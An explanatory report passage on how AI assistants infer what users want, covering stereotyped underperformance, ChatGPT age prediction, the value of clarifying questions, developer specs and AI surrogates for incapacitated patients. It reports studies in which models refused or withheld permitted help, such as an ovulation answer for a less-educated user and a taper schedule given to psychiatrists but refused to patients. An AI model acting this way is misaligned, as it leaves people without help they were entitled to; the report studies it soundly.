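Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, found changes of this kind in websites that AI models built. They asked two models for 800 websites and varied only the name and age of the person asking. Personal websites for older people were more likely to have photo galleries, men's sites used more blue, and online shops built for women had fewer files and less JavaScript (the code that makes a page interactive). Less code isn't necessarily worse, but none of these users had asked for a simpler shop. The researchers also interviewed 20 people who had built sites with ChatGPT, and most associated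 personalization with the text, not the design or code.

### Underestimating the user

Stereotypes do the most harm when they lead an assistant to underestimate what someone can understand or use. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. The 2024 version of Claude Opus answered 95.6% of science questions correctly without a biography, but only 69.3% when the biography described an Iranian with little education. It scored 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 91.7% for an American with little education, so most of the drop came from the combination of the two traits.

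The model sometimes refused to help such users with questions it answered for others. It would not tell one villager when ovulation usually occurs and instead suggested a subject closer to the villager's interests. GPT-4 showed no significant drop on the science questions in the same comparison. The biographies in some of the other tests were close to caricature. All three models in the study are now old.

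Studies of newer models find smaller gaps, mostly in how complete the answers are. For *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) worded 60 low-risk medical questions in several ways and gave them to five models. Some versions used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in less technical, less organised language. All five models left out more when answering the less technical versions, but the average difference was only 0.12 points on a 5-point scale. Reviewers with medical training found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

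Informal language alone made almost no difference to how much the models left out. They may have inferred from less technical questions that the user knew little, and cut content as well as jargon. But those questions also gave less context, which could make an answer less complete even if the models inferred nothing about the user.

Poor English has a similar effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as organisation, vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on one of these qualities was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a 5-point scale. By comparison, answers from a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

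The models didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes from the request, but they tended to match its weak organisation and plain vocabulary. A person who asks for help because they struggle to write well in English may therefore get a weaker text than a fluent writer would. The evidence on speech is more reassuring. *RedVox* (2026) found that six of eight speech models responded less safely or fairly to non-native speakers of English, but the difference was negligible for most of the models.

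The gap between the advice models give patients and the advice they give doctors is larger when a model's caution conflicts with what the person needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used pairs of requests about the same medical situation, one from a patient and one from a doctor. When safety training discourages models from giving a piece of necessary advice, they gave it to patients 13.1 percentage points less often than to doctors. For other necessary advice, there was no significant difference.

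One patient had taken a sedative for three years, had ten days of pills left and couldn't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping the drug suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus gave a schedule for reducing the dose all five times a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, but refused to give one all five times the patient asked. It did warn the patient about stopping suddenly and suggest ways to get an emergency prescription. Some of this caution was justified, since ten days is too short to come off the drug safely.

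In this case, the model had no false belief about who was asking. Any mistake it made was about what the patient could safely use and what other help they could get. Gringras also chose situations that create this conflict. The paired requests differ in wording and detail as well as in who is asking, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of identity alone.

### Guessing a user's age

Overestimating or underestimating a user's age can do harm. OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026, as it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI would enrol every user it detected as under 18.

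OpenAI's support page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT predicted users' ages in late 2026, using signals such as the topics they discussed, the times of day they used it and the age of their account. The prediction could override the date of birth a user gave, and it could change later, so an adult might suddenly be switched to the teen version.

An adult misclassified as a minor keeps their account but loses some content and features. For example, the teen version may limit graphic violence and sexual or romantic roleplay. If a new prediction moves them out of the adult version, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can then send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, and OpenAI removes the restrictions if Persona confirms they are an adult. Users give up some privacy to correct the mistake, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's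 new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some who resented having to share more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged them.

A minor whom the system misclassifies as an adult can use the adult version without the extra protections. The system has detected nothing unusual, so it gives no warning, and the minor may not want to report the mistake. A later prediction may correct it. But OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after Persona has verified it, so if Persona wrongly verified a 16-year-old as an adult, no later prediction would correct the error.

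OpenAI acknowledges on the page that age prediction isn't perfect, but gives no error rates there. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the adults. It puts 90 minors and 45 adults in the teen version and leaves 10 minors in the adult version. A stricter system would miss fewer minors but misjudge more adults. If leaving a minor unprotected is ten times as bad as restricting an adult, the earlier threshold rule favours the teen version for any user with more than about a 9% chance of being a minor. Most users just above that threshold would be adults, and restricting them is acceptable only if they can easily correct the mistake.

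Language models can also be badly calibrated when they guess age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that several current models treat a passage's style as a sign of the writer's age. For five of the six models tested, more confident guesses were not more accurate. OpenAI's system uses other signals, so its accuracy may be quite different.

Correctly predicting that a user is a minor protects them only if the system acts on the prediction. ChatGPT can alert a parent when a child may be in serious danger. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which testers posing as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert.

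### From the most harmful mistakes to the least

How much harm a mistake does depends on the stakes each time, whether the user can see the mistake, how long it lasts and how many topics it affects. Suppose a stored preference makes an assistant 10 percentage points more likely to leave out something critical, roughly the effect on Claude Haiku 5.5. Over 200 questions like Cahyono's, about 20 more answers would be incomplete, and the user would notice few of them. Most everyday questions carry no such hidden risk, so a user might take years to ask 200 that do, but a stored preference can last that long.

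This ordering is a judgment, because the studies measured different kinds of harm:

| Mistake | Stakes | Can the user see it? | How long it lasts | Topics affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a belief that the user doesn't want or can't cope with important information | High when the question involves a risk | Rarely | Until someone changes the memory | All |
| Judging a minor to be an adult | High | Possibly, but they may not object | Until a later prediction corrects it | Sensitive ones |
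| Underestimating a user because of how they write | Usually low, sometimes high | Rarely | As long as they write that way | Most |
| Judging an adult to be a minor | Usually moderate | Yes | Until they verify their age | Sensitive ones |
| Using a true memory where it is irrelevant | Usually low | Usually | Until someone deletes the memory | Many |
| Choosing the wrong tone for one answer | Low | Yes | One answer | One |

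Underestimating someone because of how they write is one of the more harmful mistakes, even if the assistant stores nothing about them. The user's next message will contain the same clues, so the assistant can repeat the mistake in every conversation, and deleting its memory won't help.

High stakes can change which mistakes do the most harm. Using an irrelevant memory usually does little harm, but applying the user's own medical history to a question about their child could be as dangerous as failing to warn them about carbon monoxide.

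## When should an assistant ask instead of guess?

An assistant should ask when the answer could change what it does and a wrong guess would do more harm than asking. In the experiments with couples, asking greatly improved predictions, while imagining the partner's view didn't help. But clarifying questions take the user's time, and the user may not know the answer. In a 2026 experiment, such questions also made people check the assistant's answer less carefully.

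### What a question is worth

The earlier threshold for acting on a guess came from comparing the guess with a safe default, but an assistant can also ask. Suppose it is 90% sure that a user wants it to send a resignation letter. Sending the letter gains 1 if the assistant is right and loses 50 if it is wrong.

- Sending the letter without asking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50, or −4.1 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
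- Asking "Shall I send it?" is worth 0.9 minus the cost of the question, if the user answers correctly. The assistant then sends the letter in the 90% of cases where the user wants that, and does nothing in the rest.

The assistant should therefore ask, unless the question somehow costs the user more than 0.9.

Now suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants a short answer, and a wrong guess loses only 1. Guessing is worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Asking is still worth 0.9 minus the question's burden on the user, so it is better than guessing only if that burden is less than 0.1. Answering a question about length may take the user as long as skimming an answer that is too long, so the assistant should usually guess.

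In general, a yes-or-no question is worth the smaller of two amounts. One is p × b, the gain the assistant gives up if it plays safe. The other is (1 − p) × c, the loss it risks if it guesses. With b equal to 1, this gives the most that a question can cost and still be worth asking:

| Chance that the guess is right | A mistake loses 1 | A mistake loses 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
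| 98% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.05 |

A question is most useful when the assistant's confidence is at the threshold for acting, because the guess and the default are equally good there. For the letter, that threshold is 98%, so an assistant that asks only when it feels unsure would skip the question when it is most useful.

A question is worth more if the answer also reveals what the user wants instead and the assistant can provide it. In the example of the short answer, asking would then be worth 1 minus the burden on the user, so asking would be justified for a burden of up to 0.2 instead of 0.1.

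### When the user doesn't know the answer

These figures hold only if the user answers correctly. Suppose users give the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever they want. Then in 81% of cases the user wants the letter sent and says yes, and in 1% the user says yes but doesn't want it sent. Asking is then worth 0.81 − 0.01 × 50, or 0.31, about a third of its earlier value. If users answer wrongly more than about 15% of the time, the assistant does better to leave the letter unsent whatever they say.

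When the stakes are low, asking can be useless even if it takes the user no effort. In the example of the short answer, asking users who are wrong 10% of the time is worth 0.81 − 0.01, or 0.80, the same as guessing. When a mistake loses as much as a correct guess gains, a question helps only if the user's answer is more reliable than the guess.

Most people know whether they want to resign today, but they are more likely to be wrong about a trade-off they haven't faced. For example, the traveller who asked for the cheapest flight got an extremely long layover. If the assistant asked "Is price your priority?", it would get the same misleading answer. It would learn more by asking whether the traveller would spend an extra night in an airport to save $80.

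Some users have no fixed preference to report. *Vision* recommends that an assistant stop trying to find one if the user's choices stay inconsistent after long observation. The assistant could then alternate between acceptable options or pick the one easiest to reverse, and ask only when the consequences are substantial.

The same paper suggests choosing a question based on what the assistant doesn't know. If a home assistant knows only what most people like, it could ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches their desk. If it already knows that, the useful question is whether the user is working on the screen now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, waiting for another reading may be better than interrupting. The researchers have not tested these proposals.

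### How to choose a question

A common way to choose a question is to pick the one that should reduce the assistant's uncertainty the most, but this can favour questions that hardly matter. Suppose an assistant is booking a hotel room and has no idea whether the user prefers a high or a low floor. Choosing the wrong floor would mean a loss of 0.2. There is also a 10% chance that the user needs step-free access, in which case booking an ordinary room would mean a loss of 20. Because the odds on the floor are even, asking about it is about twice as informative by the usual measure of information. But it prevents an average loss of only 0.1, while asking about access prevents an average loss of 2.

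*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes a method called REVOIR that chooses questions by their expected value:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the answers that users with these different intentions would give, and estimates how good its response would be after each answer.
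3. It subtracts the cost of the question. In one set of experiments, this cost rose with the length of the question and the answer.
4. It asks the best question only if that is worth more than responding immediately.

In a test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR's main advantage was that it burdened the user with fewer questions. Two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

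In the other test, an assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. When it also had descriptions of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, while a model specially trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Information about what other people tend to want evidently improved REVOIR's questions and guesses.

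Giving a model more time to reason didn't have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose its answer. All the users in these tests were language models told what they wanted, so the results don't show how REVOIR would do with people who are unsure what they want.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask better questions and tested it with real people. Their example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table, and the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

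The training used detailed descriptions of photographs, with up to 15 details hidden from each and the rest rewritten as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the model asked about. The model earned a higher reward the more hidden details it recovered. When allowed one question per hidden detail, the original model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model recovered 78%. Without any questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions and not its guesses.

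In the test with people, 76 participants each tried to recreate six photographs. They wrote a request, answered as many questions as they liked (up to 15), and received one generated image.

| Average per image | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time spent, in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

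The trained model asked fewer questions, but they were longer and fewer of them were yes-or-no, and people gave longer answers. The last row shows how much closer the image came to the photograph than one made from the participant's first request, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Both gains are small. Software measured them, so they don't show that people liked the images more.

Participants could look at the photograph the whole time but still left out details that good questions brought out. People therefore omit things they know, and those gaps are the easiest to fill by asking. The study can't show how well the method works when people are still deciding what they want.

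It also tested only which questions to ask, not when to stop, because the assistant kept asking until the participant stopped it. In the simulations, trained models that could decide when to stop usually did so too early, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower.

### Alternatives to asking

An unsure assistant can offer several options instead of asking a question or silently guessing. For example, it could write a plain and a warmer draft of the email asking for a week off. This suits people who recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. But it gives them more to read, and works only when there are few plausible options.

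An assistant can also choose an action that the user can easily undo, such as saving a draft instead of sending it, or booking a refundable room. *Vision* adds that the same level of confidence can justify different actions, depending on its source. A home assistant might adjust the lights by itself if it has often seen what this user likes in the same situation, but only suggest the change if it is relying on what other people like.

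The assistant can also state its assumption and proceed, as in "I've assumed you want the second week of March." This makes a mistake easier to catch. In the earlier example, a mistake loses 50 if it stands but only 1 if the user corrects it. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure. If users never notice the mistake, acting is worth −4.1. If a stated assumption leads them to catch 90% of mistakes, acting is worth 0.31, and if they catch 99%, it is worth 0.75. Asking is worth 0.9 minus the inconvenience of the question, so it is still better in the last case unless that inconvenience exceeds 0.15. With lower stakes, stating the assumption would often be better.

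Simulated users show the same trade-off. When they could correct a first answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. The other methods didn't adapt this way. But real people don't always check an answer against what they want, as simulated users do.

### How questions change what people check

A clarifying question can make people less likely to find the mistakes that remain. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, most of whom used AI daily or weekly. Each worked on three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, fitting a smart lock, visiting New York, renting a flat, buying a car or arranging a group dinner.

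Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could install it themselves or have someone else do it. Half the participants got a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered questions about their preferences on two of the three parts.

The recommendations were about 200 words long, and the researchers had prepared every paragraph in advance. Each participant received one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement. The faulty recommendations still followed the preferences that participants had just given. For example, a participant who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so, but with a lock that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, and the researchers told participants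 to check each recommendation against them, so participants had the information they needed to find the mistakes.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
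| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied. They asked for changes to suit their taste after 11% of recommendations, down from 19%, which is the reduction the questions were meant to produce. Their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty recommendations, which saves time when the recommendation is right and does harm when it is wrong. They didn't make people much worse at telling the two apart. In both groups, people accepted correct recommendations a little over 20 percentage points more often than faulty ones.

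In the experiment, two thirds of the recommendations were faulty in both groups, but a real assistant asks questions partly to make fewer mistakes. If people accept 52% of faulty answers instead of 39%, questions have to cut faulty answers by a quarter, for example from 20 in 100 to 15, just to keep the number people accept from rising. Questions about preferences may well do this for answers that don't suit the user, but they don't stop an assistant from overlooking a delivery date.

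### Why people missed the mistakes near the question

People who got questions accepted more flawed recommendations mainly when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those recommendations, but only 43% when the mistake was in the part it hadn't asked about, which is close to the 39% among people who got no questions. When the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, 23% of participants pointed it out in a written request, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere.

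Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the exchange makes the matter feel settled. In conversation, people use questions and answers to establish that they have understood each other well enough to move on. Someone who says they want to install the lock themselves, and then reads a plan for doing that, may feel that installation is dealt with. But the assistant has shown only that it took in the preference, and the lock may still arrive too late.

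The second explanation is that the paragraph suited participants better when the assistant had asked, because the recommendation then followed their choice. Otherwise, the researchers picked one of the two options at random. Participants may look only briefly at a paragraph that suits them, whether or not the assistant asked first.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every question also led to a better-fitting paragraph. Researchers could do so by giving some people recommendations that fit their preferences without asking them anything during the task. Zheng and colleagues suspect both explanations are partly right. A better fit would explain why people missed mistakes in particular paragraphs, and feeling that the matter was settled would explain why they felt less need to check the whole recommendation. People who have already thought about a topic may also read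 about it faster, which could explain some of the time saved.

Participants still kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they said afterwards that they had noticed the specific mistake. When they had only suspected a problem, they kept it 90% of the time, about as often as people who had noticed nothing.

Participants didn't have to live with the flat or the lock, so they may have checked less than they would for a real purchase. Other kinds of mistake may be even harder to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an unmet requirement, and only one found a statement that contradicted the assistant's sources.

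After asking a question, the assistant should do more checking itself, especially in the parts of the answer the question was about. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that it tell users which requirements it has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions, or ask them to compare the plan with an important requirement. They tested none of these remedies, and a simple "covered" label beside a topic could make people check even less.

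### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on interpreting requests. Claude's constitution, which Askell and colleagues published in January 2026, instructs Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument rewritten.

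The constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time when Claude is working alone on a long task, so it suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and reversible. It advises special caution just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the lost time. Likewise, in the calculation for the letter of resignation, the possible loss was large enough to justify a question even at high confidence.

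OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations and memories to judge what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

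*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new rules under which a model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, it should cover the plausible meanings where it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection.

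The Spec's example is a user sending an angry email they may later regret. The model can point this out and help the user think again, but it must not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have already made. Even when its prediction about a user is correct, the model should therefore raise the matter with them rather than act on the prediction.

In an earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave the simpler hypothetical case of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It told models to work out which of their actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. This test is still useful because sorting the files into folders is reasonable on almost any reading of the request, while deleting them is right on only one.

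Both companies leave the model to judge when an ambiguity is serious enough to ask about. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The tests of REVOIR suggest that at least smaller models need guidance on hard cases, since the ones that reasoned longest about ambiguous requests rarely asked what the user meant.

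## What if the person cannot be asked?

When a person can't be asked what they want, someone else has to act on a model of them. In medicine, that someone is usually a relative, and in tests relatives have been wrong about patients' wishes roughly a third of the time. Statistical predictions have done as well or slightly better, mostly by reflecting what people in general want. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a prediction, however accurate, can take the place of a person's own decision.

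*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key decisions about their treatment when these come up, for example because of a stroke or delirium. Some have written an advance directive, which tells doctors how to treat them if this happens. But many people never write one, and the directives that exist are often too vague about the decision at hand. A surrogate then decides for the patient.

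The usual standard for surrogates is substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. Suppose a woman is in a coma and her son must decide whether doctors should start dialysis. He should choose what she would choose, even if he would want something different for himself or thinks something different would be best for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this standard combines a question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way. If nobody knows enough to answer the question, surrogates decide based on the patient's best interests instead.

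### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

The main evidence is a systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), which combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma and on a ventilator for months, with little chance of waking, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time.

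Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin. Earlier conversations about treatment didn't help either, possibly because they weren't specific enough. In the experiment where couples predicted each other much better after asking, they had discussed the exact statements minutes before, whereas a family that has talked about not wanting to "end up on machines" may never have discussed antibiotics for pneumonia.

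*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* summarises another review, which found that surrogates were more accurate when the scenarios were more extreme, when they had to pick an answer, and when researchers explicitly told them to use substituted judgment. This last result suggests that some surrogates don't try to predict the patient's choice unless told to. The same article cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

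High accuracy can also come from questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. A study of strokes with the same main title as the review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about four choices involving tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. Its counts make it possible to compare the surrogates with a rule that gives every patient the most common answer:

| Choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
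|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| tPA or joining a standard trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| tPA or joining an adaptive trial | 49% | 58% |

The rule is more accurate than the surrogates every time, although they would have needed to know how most patients answer to use it. The surrogates had average-person accuracy but hardly any individual accuracy. On the first choice, only five patients refused tPA, and surrogates identified one of them. Kappa, the study's measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance.

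All these figures come from people calmly answering a questionnaire. A surrogate in a real emergency is frightened and grieving, and may find it harder to follow the medical facts, so the true accuracy could be lower.

### Predicting from what other people want

If surrogates do little better than the most common answer, a computer could supply that answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a very simple version of this idea. It used surveys of the American public to derive a rule that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise doesn't. When applied to scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates.

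Both scores are higher than 68% because the comparison left out scenarios that the public surveys didn't cover. The remaining scenarios were probably easier, since many concerned familiar things such as comas and resuscitation. The rule ignored everything about the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues expected that a version that used age, religion and other traits would do better than relatives.

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used machine learning and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the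 best accuracy was 70.6%.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (2023) reports that 65.2% of another sample from the same survey, 1,469 people aged 58 and over, wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among Starke and colleagues' participants, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model added only about five percentage points. The comparison with partners also depends on how the researchers counted partners who said they didn't know. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the medical podcast Code & Cure, notes that a fair number gave that answer and reports that demographic facts such as age and sex influenced the predictions more than people's values did.

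Language models have reached about the same accuracy. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given some of a person's choices between treatments and predicted others with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, and more samples added little.

Accuracy figures like these give equal weight to treating someone who would have refused and withholding treatment from someone who wanted it, but a family may not. Suppose the second mistake is four times as bad as the first. By the threshold rule for acting on a guess, doctors should then withhold treatment only if there is more than an 80% chance that the patient would refuse it. A model that is right 70% of the time overall can still help if it identifies the patients who are almost certain to refuse and its confidence is well calibrated.

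### Group traits and a person's own reasons

Shalowitz and colleagues illustrate their idea with a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD who has severe Alzheimer's disease and now pneumonia. They argue that if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this is strong evidence that he would too. Critics accept that the prediction may be accurate but object that it doesn't respect him. They think respecting someone's autonomy means deciding for reasons that the person held, and being a Native American man with a PhD would not be his reason for refusing antibiotics.

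The data behind such predictions can also reflect how hospitals have treated a group. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on those orders could wrongly predict that a patient wants every possible treatment when the patient has no order because they distrust doctors.

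One reply is the "personalized patient preference predictor", which a group of ethicists proposed in 2024. It would be a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and similar material. Relatives or doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want. The proposal drew more than a dozen critical responses, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to them.

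Earp and colleagues say such a model could plausibly be accurate, partly because a study of AI twins built from interviews reached about 85%. That is Park and colleagues' relative figure, which, as explained earlier, supports individual prediction less than it seems to. Earp and colleagues have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype, and they accept that only experiments can settle how accurate one would be.

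Critics also doubt that a language model can understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understand" means. A model probably can't consciously see how things fit together, but many theorists think a system can understand in a weaker sense without being conscious. Earp and colleagues add that people don't always form their preferences by reasoning. Another objection is that small changes in a question's wording can change a language model's answer. They agree that this needs careful testing, but point out that wording influences people too.

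*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that if a patient's emails and posts reveal what they would want, the family can read those passages and doesn't need a model trained on them to imitate the patient. If they don't, the model will still answer in the patient's voice, but it will base the answer on what it has learned about people in general. A family under stress may be unable to tell which case they are in. Training also removes context, so a remark about pulling the plug counts the same whether the patient was joking with a friend or speaking seriously after a funeral.

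Marchegiani would have AI search the patient's writing instead. The system would show relatives and doctors the relevant passages word for word, with the date and setting of each, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family would then weigh them.

This is a strong argument for showing the evidence, but the dilemma is less clear-cut in practice because evidence is often indirect, as it was in many of Park and colleagues' interviews. A patient may never have mentioned ventilators but may have written often about faith, pain and dependence on others. Marchegiani counts some such material as relevant, and a search could find it, but a relative would still have to combine dozens of hints into a decision. A model might do that better or worse than a tired relative. A system could show both the prediction and the passages, so that the family can reject the prediction when the passages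 don't support it.

A second reply defends prediction without claiming that it amounts to substituted judgment. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that even if relying on impersonal data can't be a way of respecting a patient's autonomy, the data can still help doctors judge the patient's best interests. Doctors in intensive care often have to make that judgment anyway, and knowing what similar people want could help them make it more accurately, consistently and quickly. This avoids the objection about reasons, because a best-interest decision isn't presented as the patient's own.

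### Which preference should the model predict?

Predictors learn from survey answers, which many people give without knowing the facts. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after resuscitation outside a hospital. Those who did were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after the researchers adjusted for differences in health and background.

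An experiment gives firmer evidence that information changes what patients choose. In *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*, 37.2% of patients in the comparison group declined resuscitation, compared with about half of those whose discussion covered the expected outcomes (1.37 times as likely). Patients who discussed the outcomes also felt less uncertain about their decision.

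A model could predict survey answers perfectly and still choose resuscitation for people who would have refused it after a five-minute talk with a doctor. A daughter who remembers her father saying he'd "want everything done" can make the same mistake. Substituted judgment means making the decision the patient would make in the actual situation, presumably after hearing the odds. Researchers could reduce the problem by explaining the outcomes to people before asking for their preferences.

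Preferences also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If 30% changed their minds about a single yes-or-no decision, even a perfect record of their earlier answers would be right only 70% of the time, about the same as surrogates and current models. The article argues that this problem limits every method, including asking relatives, so it isn't a special objection to AI. That is true, but it is still a reason not to treat an old email as decisive merely because the patient wrote it.

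### Why nobody can check the answer

Earp and colleagues concede that no method can be fully verified for the patients who need it. Doctors can't ask a patient who lacks capacity, and if they withhold treatment and the patient dies, they never find out what the patient wanted. Patients who recover can say what they want now, but the illness may have changed them, so their answer may differ from the one they would have given before.

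Researchers can also detect errors in only one direction. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, who is working towards testing such models with data from a Seattle hospital. He can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. If a model wrongly predicts that someone would refuse treatment, and doctors act on the prediction, the patient dies and cannot correct it. As of October 2025, no hospital had put an AI surrogate into use, according to experts who spoke to Ars Technica.

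Defenders of prediction answer that surrogates are just as hard to check, and that families have to decide anyway. Earp and colleagues propose giving the same hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer and comparing how well each method predicts their answers. Where possible, researchers would also study people who are about to lose capacity, and compare predictions made from older data with what these people say shortly before they lose it. These comparisons can show which method predicts better, but not how often any method is right about patients who can no longer answer.

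### What people say they want

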